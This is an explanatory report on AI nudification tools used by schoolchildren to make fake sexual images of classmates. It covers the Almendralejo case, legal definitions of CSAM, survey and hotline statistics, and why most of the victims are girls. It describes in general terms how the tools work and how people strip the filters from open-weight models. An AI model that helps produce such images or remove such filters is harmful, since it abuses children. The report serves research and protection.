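# AI-generated sexual images of minors in schools and messaging apps, and the case for heightened audit of the tools

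## What are nudification tools, and what is the material they produce called?

A nudification tool uses AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. In many countries, pupils, mostly boys, have used these tools on pictures of classmates, mostly girls, and shared the results by phone. Because the people pictured are children, the law in many places treats the images much like recordings of sexual abuse. One of the first cases to attract attention abroad happened in Almendralejo, a town of about 30,000 people in south-western Spain.

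In August or September 2023 a group of boys there copied photographs of twenty girls, aged eleven to fifteen, from their social media profiles and ran them through at least two AI applications. They then shared the fakes in two WhatsApp groups. These details come from the court's findings, which the criminal lawyer Sánchez Benítez (2025) obtained and analysed in *¿Es posible sancionar penalmente en España la difusión de las deepfakes pornográficas?* He also repeats a press report that one of the girls swore to her parents that she had done nothing. The boys were not AI experts, and they paid ten euros for 25 images, according to *The Almendralejo case* (Rodriguez Martinez and Rosado, 2023). The case became public when one girl's mother described it in a live Instagram broadcast. The Irish Times (2025) reported that some of the pictures had also reached pornographic websites by the time parents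 knew.

Accounts differ on how many girls the boys targeted. Gobierno de España's *Informe técnico sobre la posible responsabilidad penal* (2026), a report by three Spanish ministries, puts the number at more than twenty, aged eleven to seventeen. The court's figure is more reliable, but it covers only the girls named in the charges, and there may have been others.

On 20 June 2024 the juvenile court in Badajoz found fifteen boys responsible for twenty offences of degrading treatment and twenty of distributing child pornography. It gave them a year's probation, with classes on sex and relationships, equality and the responsible use of technology, and ordered their phones to be wiped and returned. The judgment includes no damages, which surprised Sánchez Benítez.

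Spain's data protection agency had opened its own inquiry in September 2023, and two years later it fined one of the boys 2,000 euros. Calero (2025), in *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors*, reported for Reuters that he paid only 1,200 because he admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily. The sexual content of the images played little part in the agency's reasoning, which was that a person's face is personal data and the boy had no lawful ground for processing it. Gobierno de España says this may be the first decision of its kind by any EU country. Sánchez Benítez wonders whether it punished the same boy twice for the same act. One girl's father told a newspaper that wrecking his daughter's mental health had cost the culprits only 1,200 euros, while another girl's mother said she had wanted the boys educated, not made to pay.

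Similar cases have followed in other Spanish schools. In July 2026 the Civil Guard began investigating a fourteen-year-old in Logroño over fake images of nine schoolmates, which drew about 40,000 views before they were removed, according to *Qué hacer si te encuentras tu cara o la de un menor* (2023, updated December 2026), a guide by the fact-checking outlet Maldita.es.

### How software can alter part of a photograph

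Most current image generators are diffusion models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains that such a model learns from billions of captioned pictures which shapes, colours and textures go with which words. To make a new picture, it starts from random visual noise and removes the noise in steps, each bringing the picture closer to the user's description.

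The same process can replace one region of an existing photograph with something that matches its surroundings, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. People often use this to remove strangers from holiday photos. An older technique, still common for swapping faces, trains two neural networks against each other. One generates images, and the other classifies them as real or generated.

Nudification tools keep the person's real face and invent a nude body based on patterns in pictures of other people. They have to invent it because a photograph of a dressed person holds no information about the body underneath. Much of the legal argument later in this report is about what exactly has been violated when the body in the image is invented.

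The word "deepfake" (a realistic AI fake of a real person) dates from 2017, when making one took some skill and effort. Ó Ciardha and colleagues place the big change in 2021 and 2022, when developers released diffusion models that anyone could download, and people without technical training began to misuse them. Vendors of ready-made tools now supply any expertise still required, so the customer only has to provide a photograph. NCMEC's *Back-to-School Checklist* (2026), written for parents by the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, describes the process as "just a few clicks".

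### Dedicated tools, general-purpose tools and altered models

A dedicated tool is an app, website or bot whose main purpose is nudification. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes these products as having a low barrier to entry, and users typically pay for them in credits. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that children who make such images of other children often use dedicated tools, and that many of these tools now do more than remove clothing. When Euronews reporters asked the vendor in the Almendralejo case about its rules, it said it took age checks seriously but would not describe them, for "security reasons". It also claimed to have strict policies on consent but did not say what they were.

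General-purpose image tools are the generators, editors and chatbots that people use for ordinary pictures. NCMEC warns parents that free ones can produce the same fakes. To prevent this, vendors can keep abuse material out of the training data, refuse certain requests and check pictures before delivering them. Removing this material from the data is not enough by itself, since a model trained on innocent pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Not every developer removes it, either. One researcher found links to abuse material in a widely used training set of five billion images.

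People also use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Some train these models further to produce sexual images or remove the developer's built-in filters, and nobody can stop them once they have the files. Medeiros and colleagues compared two large internet forums over 165 days in 2025. On one, technically skilled users traded altered models and advice, while the other mostly carried promotion for ready-made apps. The altered model mentioned most on the technical forum came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on the other. Much of the technical forum's effort went into fakes of famous women, so its users should not be assumed to resemble the typical schoolboy.

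These categories overlap. A dedicated tool can run an altered open-weight model behind a simple upload button, and the pupil who uses it may not know. The distinction still matters for auditing. A company with a general-purpose tool has a legitimate product to protect, and an auditor can tell it what to fix. An auditor could probably recommend nothing to the vendor of a dedicated tool except closing down. Maldita.es' *Porno creado con IA sin consentimiento de las víctimas* (2025), since updated, explains that the EU has banned such tools since 2 December 2026. When someone runs an altered model on their own computer, there may be no vendor to audit.

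### CSAM and NCII

Most of what these tools produce is called CSAM or NCII. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of a person under 18, whether recorded with a camera or generated by AI. Many statutes, including Spain's, still use the older term "child pornography". Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is nude or sexual imagery of a person of any age, made or shared without that person's consent.

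Whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depends on the age of the person shown, while whether it is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) depends on that person's consent. A fake nude of a fifteen-year-old classmate is both, and a fake nude of her adult teacher is only NCII. A sexual picture of a child who does not exist may be CSAM, depending on the country, but it cannot be NCII because there is no real person to give or refuse consent. A sexual picture that a sixteen-year-old willingly takes of herself can still be CSAM, because her consent does not change how it is classified.

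Researchers also distinguish AI-generated CSAM, which is entirely synthetic, from AI-manipulated CSAM, which starts from a real picture. Nudified photographs of classmates are AI-manipulated CSAM.

### When is a nudified picture CSAM in law?

This material has traditionally been banned outright because every image records a crime against a child, but nobody films any abuse to make a nudified photograph. Since a 2015 reform, Spain's criminal code has counted "realistic images" as child pornography, and the state prosecutor's office has issued guidance to treat real and virtual material the same way, according to Gobierno de España. This allowed a court to convict fifteen boys of distributing child pornography even though the bodies in the pictures were fake.

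American law reaches a similar result less directly. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on wholly virtual child pornography because it violated free speech. The Court left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of identifiable children, which lawyers call "morphed" images. A legal scholar writing in Route Fifty (2025) concludes that deepfake pornography of real minors is "almost certainly" illegal, and regards pictures of invented children as the harder question. Childlight, a research institute on child sexual exploitation, finds federal law fairly robust but also sees a gap in how it covers invented children. This gap matters less in school cases, because the pictures are meant to show a girl everyone recognises.

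State laws vary more. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025) found that some states covered only images involving the physical abuse of a child, which excluded morphed pictures. WashU Law's *Explicit Images* contrasts an Arizona law that requires an actual minor with a Texas law that does not and may therefore conflict with the 2002 ruling.

Nudity alone does not make a picture CSAM under many of these definitions. The Spanish code requires either sexually explicit conduct or a display of a minor's sexual organs for mainly sexual purposes. According to a commentary from the UNC School of Government, the constitutional test in the United States concerns actual minors engaged in sexual activity. Federal law extends that to the "lascivious" display of the genitals, and judges have argued for decades over what "lascivious" means. The usual reason for these limits is to exclude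 family photographs, such as those of a child in the bath. As a result, a fake that shows a schoolgirl undressed and nothing more may or may not qualify, depending on the picture, the statute and the judge.

The well-known Almendralejo case does little to settle this. The court's findings of fact fitted the Spanish definition, but the boys accepted the charges, so no defence lawyer argued the point at trial. The prosecution also had a charge of degrading treatment, which did not depend on the definition. Sánchez Benítez thinks that offence suits such cases best, and rejects the privacy offences because a fake exposes nothing private. Lawyers consulted by Maldita.es disagree and would consider charging the disclosure of secrets. Sánchez Benítez's argument is more convincing about what the picture contains, though probably not about how the girl in it feels.

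Legal labels for this material can vary widely within one state, as they do in Pennsylvania. The state passed a law in 2024 to bring explicit AI images of minors within its child abuse statutes, and in Lancaster County two boys admitted 59 counts of sexual abuse of children over altered photographs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that a juvenile in Radnor faced a charge of harassment, and that prosecutors charged two in the Council Rock district with unlawfully disseminating sexually explicit material. Juvenile proceedings are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the charges differed because of the pictures, the evidence or just the prosecutors.

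A picture that does not meet the definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) will usually still count as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which generally requires only nudity and a lack of consent. The girl depicted is therefore rarely without a legal remedy, but the classification affects how serious the offence is and how quickly a platform must act.

### Four terms from the technical side

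Hash matching is the standard way to find known abuse images. A program reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. This method finds only copies, so it will miss a fake that a pupil has just made until someone reports it and its hash is added to the list.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. The company that carries the message, such as WhatsApp, cannot see a picture inside it, so it cannot use its own servers to check the picture against a list.

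Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find and fix its weaknesses. Testers of an image tool try to make it produce forbidden pictures, which is a legal problem when making the picture is itself a crime.

An audit checks a system, and its vendor's claims about it, against a stated standard. A heightened audit is stricter than a vendor's checks on itself. Outside testers conduct it with deeper access than ordinary users have, and they repeat it as the tool changes.

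## How many schoolchildren are affected?

Between 4% and 6% of American teenagers say someone has made a fake nude of them. This estimate comes from three online surveys in 2024 and 2025. People answer such surveys unreliably, so the true rate could be half that or much higher. Journalists know of far fewer cases. In April 2026, WIRED and Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted about 90 affected schools and 600 affected pupils.

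Published figures run from 1% to 44%, mostly because they describe different groups. These include pupils who appear in such an image, know someone who does, have seen one or have made one. People often quote a figure for one group as if it described another.

### Who asked whom

Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, has published two of the surveys. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 online between 27 September and 7 October 2024, of whom 724 were under 18. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) surveyed 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 online between 12 November and 1 December 2025, but asked only the 657 teenagers among them about fake nudes.

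The third is *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises families on media. It covers 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17, surveyed between 21 November and 9 December 2025. The research firm Burson worked on all three surveys, and the last two ran at almost the same time, so the three are less independent of one another than they look.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, asked pupils what they had heard about at their own school. *In Deep Trouble* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2024) surveyed 1,316 public school pupils in grades 9 to 12 (roughly ages 14 to 18), 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents in the summer of 2024. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) covered the following school year. Its sample was 1,030 pupils and 806 teachers, surveyed between June and August 2025, according to K-12 Dive.

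| Survey | Appears in one | Knows someone who does | Has seen one | Has made one | Has heard of one at school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 (ages 13–17) | 6% | 12% | – | 1% | – |
| Thorn, 2025 (ages 13–17) | 4% | – | 7% | 2% | – |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 (ages 13–17) | about 5% | – | 44% (any AI sexual content) | 8% (any AI sexual content) | – |
| Laird and colleagues, 2024 (grades 9–12) | – | – | – | – | 15% |
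| Laird and colleagues, 2025 (grades 9–12) | – | – | – | – | 12% |

### Pupils who appear in the images

Thorn asked respondents in its 2024 and 2025 surveys whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". In the 2024 survey, 6% of teenagers said yes, as did 6% of the whole sample, which included people up to age 20. In the 2025 survey, 4% of teenagers said yes.

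Common Sense Media asked the 586 teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content whom it showed, and 11% said they had seen content showing themselves. That is about 64 people, or 5% of the full sample. The agreement with Thorn is partly luck, since the two surveys asked different questions and so counted different people. A girl who knows that a fake of her exists but has never seen it would answer yes to Thorn's question but would be missing from the 5%. A boy who altered his own picture for a joke would be in the 5%, but Thorn's question should leave him out because it asked about images someone else had made. Common Sense Media found that 24% of the boys who had made AI sexual content had made some of themselves.

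Neither question covers who made the picture, so a former boyfriend at another school counts, as does a stranger trying to extort money. The 4% to 6% is therefore a rate for teenagers in general. The share whose own classmates made the picture must be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

The surveys probably miss some victims, mainly because a pupil can only report an image she knows about. In Thorn's 2024 sample, 24 people admitted making fake nudes of others, and 27% of them said they had never shown the result to anyone. The group is tiny, but if the pattern holds at all, a fair number of victims don't know the images exist. The surveys also recruited children through their parents, who had to consent first, and in Common Sense Media's case the parent handed over the device. Thorn concedes that children who have suffered severe harm online, or who live in very restrictive homes, may be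 the least likely to take part.

Surveys can also overcount victims, a problem that gets less attention. When something is rare, a few careless or joking answers can make up a large share of the total. If 2% of students are victims and 2% of the rest tick "yes" by mistake or for fun, the survey will report about 4%, and about half of those cases will be false. Both organisations screened out bots and people who failed attention checks, which must help, but a teenager who answers as a joke can still pass. In both of Thorn's teenage samples, boys reported appearing in fake nudes more often than girls did, which is at least odd, since the known cases are overwhelmingly about girls. In 2024 the rate among boys aged 13 and 14 was 10%, and Thorn wants that result investigated.

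A similar doubt applies to the CDT figures. In the 2025 survey, 21% of pupils who said their school used AI in many ways had heard of a sexual deepfake there, compared with 6% or 7% of the other pupils. Laird and colleagues present this as a risk that grows with a school's use of AI, and it may be. But pupils who know more about AI will also recognise more deepfakes, and some people tick more boxes than others regardless of the question.

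The samples are another weakness. Thorn's 2025 survey and Common Sense Media's both used opt-in panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, then weighted the answers to match the census by age, race and region. Weighting can correct for having too few boys or southerners, but not for volunteers differing from other people in ways the census does not record. Common Sense Media calls its sample nationally representative and gives a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, but that is the standard margin for a random sample of 1,314 and is better read as a minimum for a panel of volunteers.

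### Pupils who know a victim, have seen an image or have made one

In Thorn's 2024 survey, 13% of the whole sample and 12% of the teenagers personally knew someone who had been the target of a fake nude while under 18. This is surprisingly low, because a teenager typically knows dozens of others, and if 6% of them were victims, far more than 12% of teenagers ought to know one. Perhaps most victims keep quiet, or they are concentrated in a few schools and circles of friends. Some of the 6% may also not be victims. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, though the first fits Thorn's finding that only 37% of the 45 teenagers who said it had happened to them had told friends they knew offline.

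It is harder to measure how many schoolchildren have seen such an image, because a good fake looks like a photograph. In 2025, 7% of teenagers told Thorn that they had seen a fake nude of another young person, and 13% were not sure. With so many unsure, the 7% could easily be off by half.

Common Sense Media's 44% is a different measure. It is the share of teenagers who had seen any sexual content they believed was AI-generated, including pictures of people in revealing clothes. Most of them had come across it by accident. Among those who had seen such content, 76% had seen fictional characters, 64% had seen celebrities, and 19% had seen friends, peers or other people they knew. That 19% is about 8% of all the teenagers surveyed, which is close to Thorn's 7% and is the relevant figure for schools.

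The same difference in definition explains most of the gap between the 2% of teenagers who told Thorn in 2025 that they had made a fake nude of someone and the 8% who told Common Sense Media that they had made AI sexual content. Someone who generated a sexual picture of a cartoon character would count towards the 8% but not the 2%. Among teenagers who had made such content or knew someone who had, 63% told Common Sense Media that it showed themselves or people they knew. More than half of that group had made none themselves, so multiplying 8% by 63% does not give a rate of offending.

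Self-reports of making these images are probably too low, since teenagers have to admit to something most of them know is illegal. The self-reports also include images of adults. Of the 24 people aged 20 or under who told Thorn in 2024 that they had made such images, 62% had made them of an adult and 36% of a minor. Some makers use general-purpose image tools, according to a 2026 study by Steel cited by Common Sense Media, so a survey question that mentions only nudification apps may miss them.

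### Figures that people misquote

Laird and colleagues found that 15% of high school pupils had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in 2023–24. The best-known wrong figure is 40%, which is the share who knew of a deepfake of any kind. Some 18% had heard of a harmless one, and 18% of one that was offensive without being sexual, such as a fake recording of racist remarks. The groups overlap. *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit ‘Deepfakes.’ Are Schools Prepared?* (Langreo, 2024) reported the 40% accurately, but a hurried reader could easily take it to refer to sexual images, because the headline is about them and the figure appears early in the article.

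Even the 15% overstates how many pupils had heard of a sexual deepfake of a fellow pupil, because "someone connected with their school" includes staff. Of the pupils who had heard of a sexual deepfake, 79% said it showed a student, which is roughly 12% of all pupils. Of the teachers who knew of a sexual deepfake at their school, 43% said it showed a member of staff.

Laird and colleagues also multiplied their 15% by the 15.32 million pupils in American public high schools to estimate that 2.3 million had heard of a sexual deepfake. This figure can't be used to estimate the number of victims, because everyone in a school of a thousand pupils may have heard of the same picture.

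An earlier Thorn survey has been misreported more subtly. In November 2023 Thorn asked 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 about their friends and classmates, and 11% said they believed that some of them had used AI to make nudes of other children. Another 10% preferred not to answer. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reports this belief as knowledge. Common Sense Media goes further and describes the children as personally knowing someone who had done it. When Thorn asked about personal acquaintance in 2024, 7% said they knew someone who had made a fake nude of another minor. A higher figure for belief is to be expected, since children also hear rumours about people they don't know personally.

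Common Sense Media's 11% figure can be misread in the same way. It is the share of viewers who had seen themselves, and these viewers make up 5% of all teenagers.

### Beyond the United States

The largest estimate comes from UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, which said in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in eleven countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a single year. In some of the countries, this was as many as one child in 25. The estimate covers only these eleven countries, which include Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan but not the United States. Researchers projected the total by applying the rate in each country's survey to its population of children, so a small error in the rate for a populous country changes the total a lot.

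UNICEF's figure of one in 25 is the same as Thorn's latest figure of 4%, but UNICEF's covers one year and Thorn's covers a teenager's whole life so far. If both are right, children in the worst-affected of the eleven countries face a considerably higher risk than American teenagers do.

### The cases that people have counted

A tally like WIRED and Indicator's can include only cases that became public, usually because police brought charges, a family sued or parents talked to a reporter. Education Week's *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025) describes one such case in Louisiana, where AI-generated nudes spread through a middle school in the autumn of 2025 and two boys faced charges. The tally averages about seven pupils per school, but single cases can be much bigger. Common Sense Media reports that boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made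 fake images of more than 30 girls in October 2023.

Hotlines for reporting abuse material give far larger numbers, but these are the least useful for judging what happens in schools. NCMEC, the American clearing house, received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In 2025 it received more than a million, but the great majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it was gathering to train AI models. Most of that year's "AI-related" reports therefore had little to do with anyone, pupils included, using AI to make an image. The number of reports also doesn't show how many children are affected, because several reports can concern one image and one report can concern hundreds.

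The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, confirmed 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Its analysts review each item to judge whether it is illegal, so the count is more reliable than a count of reports. But they work mainly with material from websites and forums where adults trade it. A picture that stays in one class's group chat won't reach the hotline unless someone reports it.

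### What 4% means in a school of 1,000

At Thorn's 2025 rate, 40 pupils in a secondary school of 1,000 would say that someone has made a fake nude of them.

For a share p in a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.04 and n = 657, the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so the national rate could lie between 2.5% and 5.5%, or 25 to 55 pupils in a school of 1,000. Weighting widens the range somewhat, and the formula does not account for errors caused by respondents volunteering for the survey, answering as a joke, or not knowing they are victims.

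Victims are probably concentrated in certain schools, because a single group of boys can target twenty or thirty girls, as happened in Almendralejo and Westfield. Many schools would have only a handful of victims and a few would have dozens, so 40 is not a reliable estimate for any one school.

These 40 victims would also have accumulated over several years, because the question was whether it had "ever" happened. If they were spread evenly over three years, there would be about 13 new victims a year. Some would never tell an adult. Of the 45 teenage victims in Thorn's 2024 survey, 48% had told a parent or another trusted relative, 34% had reported the person responsible to the school and 30% had gone to the police. At those rates, about 14 of the 40 victims would report to the school, or fewer than five a year, and 12 would go to the police. These rates are rough because they come from only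 45 victims, and the 14 could be as few as 8 or as many as 19.

Nationally, 4% of the 15.32 million pupils in public high schools is about 610,000, roughly a thousand times the number in WIRED and Indicator's tally. Victims who don't tell their school account for some of this gap, but not most of it. If a third of victims report to their school, about 200,000 have done so, and nearly all of those reports must have ended without a news story. Any one case could plausibly stay out of the news, because schools keep discipline confidential, juvenile courts mostly sit in private, and families have good reason to avoid reporters. It is harder to believe that nearly all of 200,000 cases did, even allowing for incidents with many victims.

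The survey rate is therefore probably too high as a measure of what classmates do to each other. Some of the 610,000 were targeted by people outside school, and others probably reflect inaccurate answers. But even if only one in ten of the teenagers who said yes to Thorn was the victim of a schoolmate, there would still be about 61,000 victims in American public high schools, about a hundred times the tally of 600. It seems safe to treat the 600 as a count of the cases that became public and to learn from it what such cases look like, but it is far too low as an estimate of how many pupils are affected.

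### Is it getting more common?

Only two sets of surveys come close to repeating a question, and neither shows a rise.

In Thorn's surveys, the share of teenagers who had ever appeared in a fake nude went from 6% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, with the same key question both times. Thorn reports both figures but rightly does not claim a fall, since the difference of 2 points is within the margin of about 2.3 and could be due to chance alone. Teenagers who were 13 to 16 in 2024 were also mostly still in the age range a year later, and any who had already been victims would still count. If victims were spread evenly over the five ages, the rate could not have dropped below about 5% in one year, even if nobody had made a new image. At least part of the apparent fall must therefore come from the samples. The share of teenagers who admitted making a fake nude rose from 1% to 2%, which is just as likely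 to be noise.

In the CDT's surveys, the share of pupils who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school fell from 15% to 12%, and the figure for teachers fell from 11% to 8%. Each drop is slightly larger than its margin of error, if the samples are treated as random and the wording stayed the same. Chance is also a less likely explanation when two separate groups move together. But the pupils' question is about what they have heard, and fake nudes were new enough in 2023–24 that one incident might have been discussed across a whole school. A year later, pupils may have been less interested in passing such news on. Awareness of deepfakes of every kind also fell, from 40% to 36%, which fits a general loss of novelty at least as well as a decline in abuse.

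Thorn's 11% figure from 2023 does not belong in either series because it measured beliefs about other people and included children as young as nine. The 13% who knew a victim in 2024 were answering a different question, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence of a rise.

The steep increases are all in the hotline figures, which grow when companies search harder or report differently as well as when people make more images. The Internet Watch Foundation's jump from 13 videos to 3,440 is too large to be explained by searching and reporting alone, and very likely reflects how much better video generators became in 2025. But that figure covers only video, and mostly adult offenders. A yearly survey would show whether the problem in schools is growing if it asked pupils about the past twelve months, as UNICEF did, and also asked who had made the image, but no one has yet published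 two rounds of such a survey.

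## Why are most of those depicted girls, and what does it do to them?

In the best-documented school cases, every known victim was a girl: twenty in the Almendralejo judgment and more than thirty at Westfield High School. But cases that become public are a poor sample, because a boy whose friends share a fake of him as a joke is unlikely to appear in a judgment or a newspaper.

Hotline analysts examine the images directly, so their counts don't depend on victims coming forward. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* covers 4,586 AI images that analysts judged illegal in 2025. Girls made up 97% of the children in them, compared with 98% in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 such images for the first half of 2026. Girls appeared in 98% of those for which analysts recorded age and sex.

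Girls are also the majority in abuse imagery overall, but by a smaller margin. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Sex of Children* puts them at 77% across all the abuse images its staff assessed in 2025. That is roughly three girls for every boy, compared with about 32 in the AI images. Something about AI, or about the people who use it to create these images, makes the imbalance much larger.

However, these images come mainly from adults who trade them, as the children's ages indicate. In 2025, 44% of the AI images showed children aged 7 to 10, younger than the victims in most school cases. The Internet Watch Foundation suggests that younger children may be easier for image generators to imitate than children in early puberty. It also warns that some people make many images of one child, so the 97% is a share of images, not victims.

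Police figures could show whether the same imbalance holds for crimes between pupils, but they are hard to find. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 56% of law enforcement professionals had come across nudification tools used on minors, but they give no breakdown by sex.

Boys are the majority when children report the images themselves. Report Remove, a British service that the Internet Watch Foundation runs with the counselling line Childline, lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. According to the foundation's *Analysis of Report Remove*, boys appeared in 79% of the 2,963 illegal images that children reported in 2025. Most of those are real pictures that the children took themselves. Still, the foundation's own searches that year found mostly girls, so anyone who quotes a share of girls should also say how the images were found.

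| Source | What it counts | Share who are girls |
|---|---|---|
| Almendralejo judgment | 20 victims | 100% |
| Westfield High School | More than 30 known victims | 100% |
| Internet Watch Foundation, 2025 | 4,586 illegal AI images | 97% |
| Pandey, first half of 2026 | 6,310 illegal AI images | 98%, where analysts recorded age and sex |
| Internet Watch Foundation, 2025 | All abuse images, AI or not | 77% |
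| Internet Watch Foundation, 2025 | 2,963 illegal images that children reported of themselves, mostly real | 21% |

### Why do surveys find so many boys?

Girls are not a large majority of those depicted in surveys of teenagers either. In 2024, Thorn found a high rate among boys aged 13 and 14, which only women aged 18 to 20 matched. Joking answers probably don't fully explain the boys' rate.

Common Sense Media found a similar pattern. Among teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 28% of boys had seen some that showed themselves or people they knew, compared with 19% of girls. These figures count viewers, so they don't show that boys are depicted more often. If a boy makes a fake of one girl and sends it to twenty friends, all twenty can answer yes, and so can she if she sees it. Boys also have more opportunities to see such pictures, since 27% of them know someone who has shared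 AI sexual content, compared with 18% of girls.

Among teenagers who had seen any such content, 13% of the boys and 8% of the girls had seen some of themselves. That is about 41 boys and 19 girls, or 6% and 3% of all the boys and girls surveyed. Some had made the pictures themselves, which boys do more often. Excluding everyone who could have done so leaves roughly 24 boys and 15 girls, or 3.7% and 2.5%, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

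A 2024 British survey has the same problem. Internet Matters, a non-profit that works on children's online safety, found that teenage boys were twice as likely as girls to report "experience with a nude deepfake", a phrase that can cover much more than appearing in one.

Some boys are victims too, especially of extortion, in which someone threatens to publish a sexual picture unless the child pays. Of the 1,175 Report Remove reports that contained illegal images in 2025, 394 showed signs of extortion, and boys made 98% of those. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) says that the number of extortion reports had passed the 2025 total by October, and that boys were involved in 95% of the cases.

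Extortionists usually trick a boy into sending a real picture by offering to swap nudes, but they can also fake one. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of financial extortion reports in which 11% of those with identifiable tactics involved fabricated sexual images of the child. Reports of suspected fakes to Report Remove are also rising. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 420 in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025. It does not break these down by sex, and the counts rely on the child's own judgment of what is fake and include images edited without AI.

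Extortion may also help explain why so many boys report being victims in surveys. A blackmailer has to tell the victim that the picture exists for the threat to work, but a boy who makes a fake of a classmate has good reason to hide it from her. Surveys can count only victims who know about the pictures, so they probably miss more girls than boys.

### Why classmates mostly target girls

Boys make more of this material than girls do. In Common Sense Media's survey, 11% of boys and 4% of girls said they had made AI-generated sexual content. If there are equal numbers of boys and girls, about 73% of the makers are boys. Even if every boy had made pictures only of girls, and every girl only of boys, girls would be the targets of about 73% of makers, well below the share of girls among those depicted in the known cases.

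Of the 24 makers in Thorn's sample, 74% said they had made fakes of females, almost exactly the same share. The match is partly luck, because with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 92%. Many of those makers had also targeted adults.

The rest of the gap may come from how many pictures each maker produces. The surveys count makers, while the hotline and the courts count images or victims, so a few prolific boys could raise the share of girls from three-quarters to nearly all. A boy who makes fakes of thirty girls in his year adds thirty girls to the count of victims, while a girl who makes one fake of a former boyfriend adds one boy. Asking makers how many people they had targeted would settle whether this explains the gap, but no survey described here did so.

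The sex of the victim seems to depend a great deal on the maker's motive. The makers among Thorn's respondents mentioned sexual curiosity, pleasure, revenge and pressure from friends. One boy of 15 wanted to see what it would look like, and a boy of 14 wanted to get back at people who had bullied him. Most boys are attracted to girls, so those who act out of curiosity or for pleasure mostly depict girls. A boy who wants revenge could as easily depict another boy. Extortionists, who want money, mostly pick boys.

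Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that the tools turn a fantasy about a classmate that might have stayed private into an image others can see. Teenagers had such fantasies long before AI, without harming anyone. On this account, the boys who make these images need not be worse than earlier generations of boys, who lacked the tools. That is plausible for boys who are merely curious, but it does not excuse those who share the images. Of the makers in Thorn's survey, 65% had shared their fakes in some way, and 30% had shared them with pupils at their school.

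The design of the tools may also be a cause, though it is the hardest one to test. A tool that learned to invent bodies mainly from pictures of women should produce worse images of men, so users may make fewer of them. The hotline's explanation for the ages in AI imagery also assumes that people make more of what a generator does well. A vendor who expects male customers looking for pictures of women also has a commercial reason to train and advertise the tool for that purpose.

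However, the extortion cases show that criminals can already make fake images of boys that are good enough to frighten them, so the technology does not rule it out. Vendors may be following existing demand, and the sex of the people depicted cannot show whether the demand or the tool design came first. A fair test would give the same tools photographs of consenting men and women and compare the results. Until someone does that, the sex and motives of the people who make the images look like the better-supported explanation, and tool design probably widens the imbalance.

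### What it does to them

Much of the evidence on harm is testimony from victims or the opinions of clinicians and other teenagers. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare victims with similar pupils who were not targeted, ideally before and after the abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that it is not yet clear whether AI-made abuse images cause a distinct pattern of trauma.

Thorn asked 82 people aged 13 to 20 what they did after learning of a fake nude of themselves. Of these, 84% looked for help of some kind, and the most common step was to block the person responsible, which 48% did. Among teenagers who had not been targeted, 72% thought they would tell a parent or another trusted adult, but only 48% of teenage victims had done so. Even with so few victims, the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. Shame is an obvious explanation, but the same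 gap could arise without it if people are bad at predicting what they would do.

Common Sense Media also measured withdrawal from posting, but among teenagers in general. It found that 71% of girls and 62% of boys were at least somewhat worried about appearing in a sexual deepfake. Of the worried teenagers, 30% had made their accounts private, 23% posted pictures of themselves less often and 14% had stopped completely. Those who stopped make up about 9% of all teenagers, roughly twice the share who say they have appeared in a fake nude. The fear therefore changes the lives of many teenagers who haven't been targeted. It probably changes victims' lives more, though these figures don't measure how much more.

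The testimony describes much worse harm. Common Sense Media cites a 2025 report by the Children's Commissioner for England in which victims describe anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the charity that runs Childline, told the Internet Watch Foundation that the children who call are often "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn". People who contact a helpline or an official inquiry are likely to be among the worst affected, so their accounts show how severe the harm can be but may not be typical.

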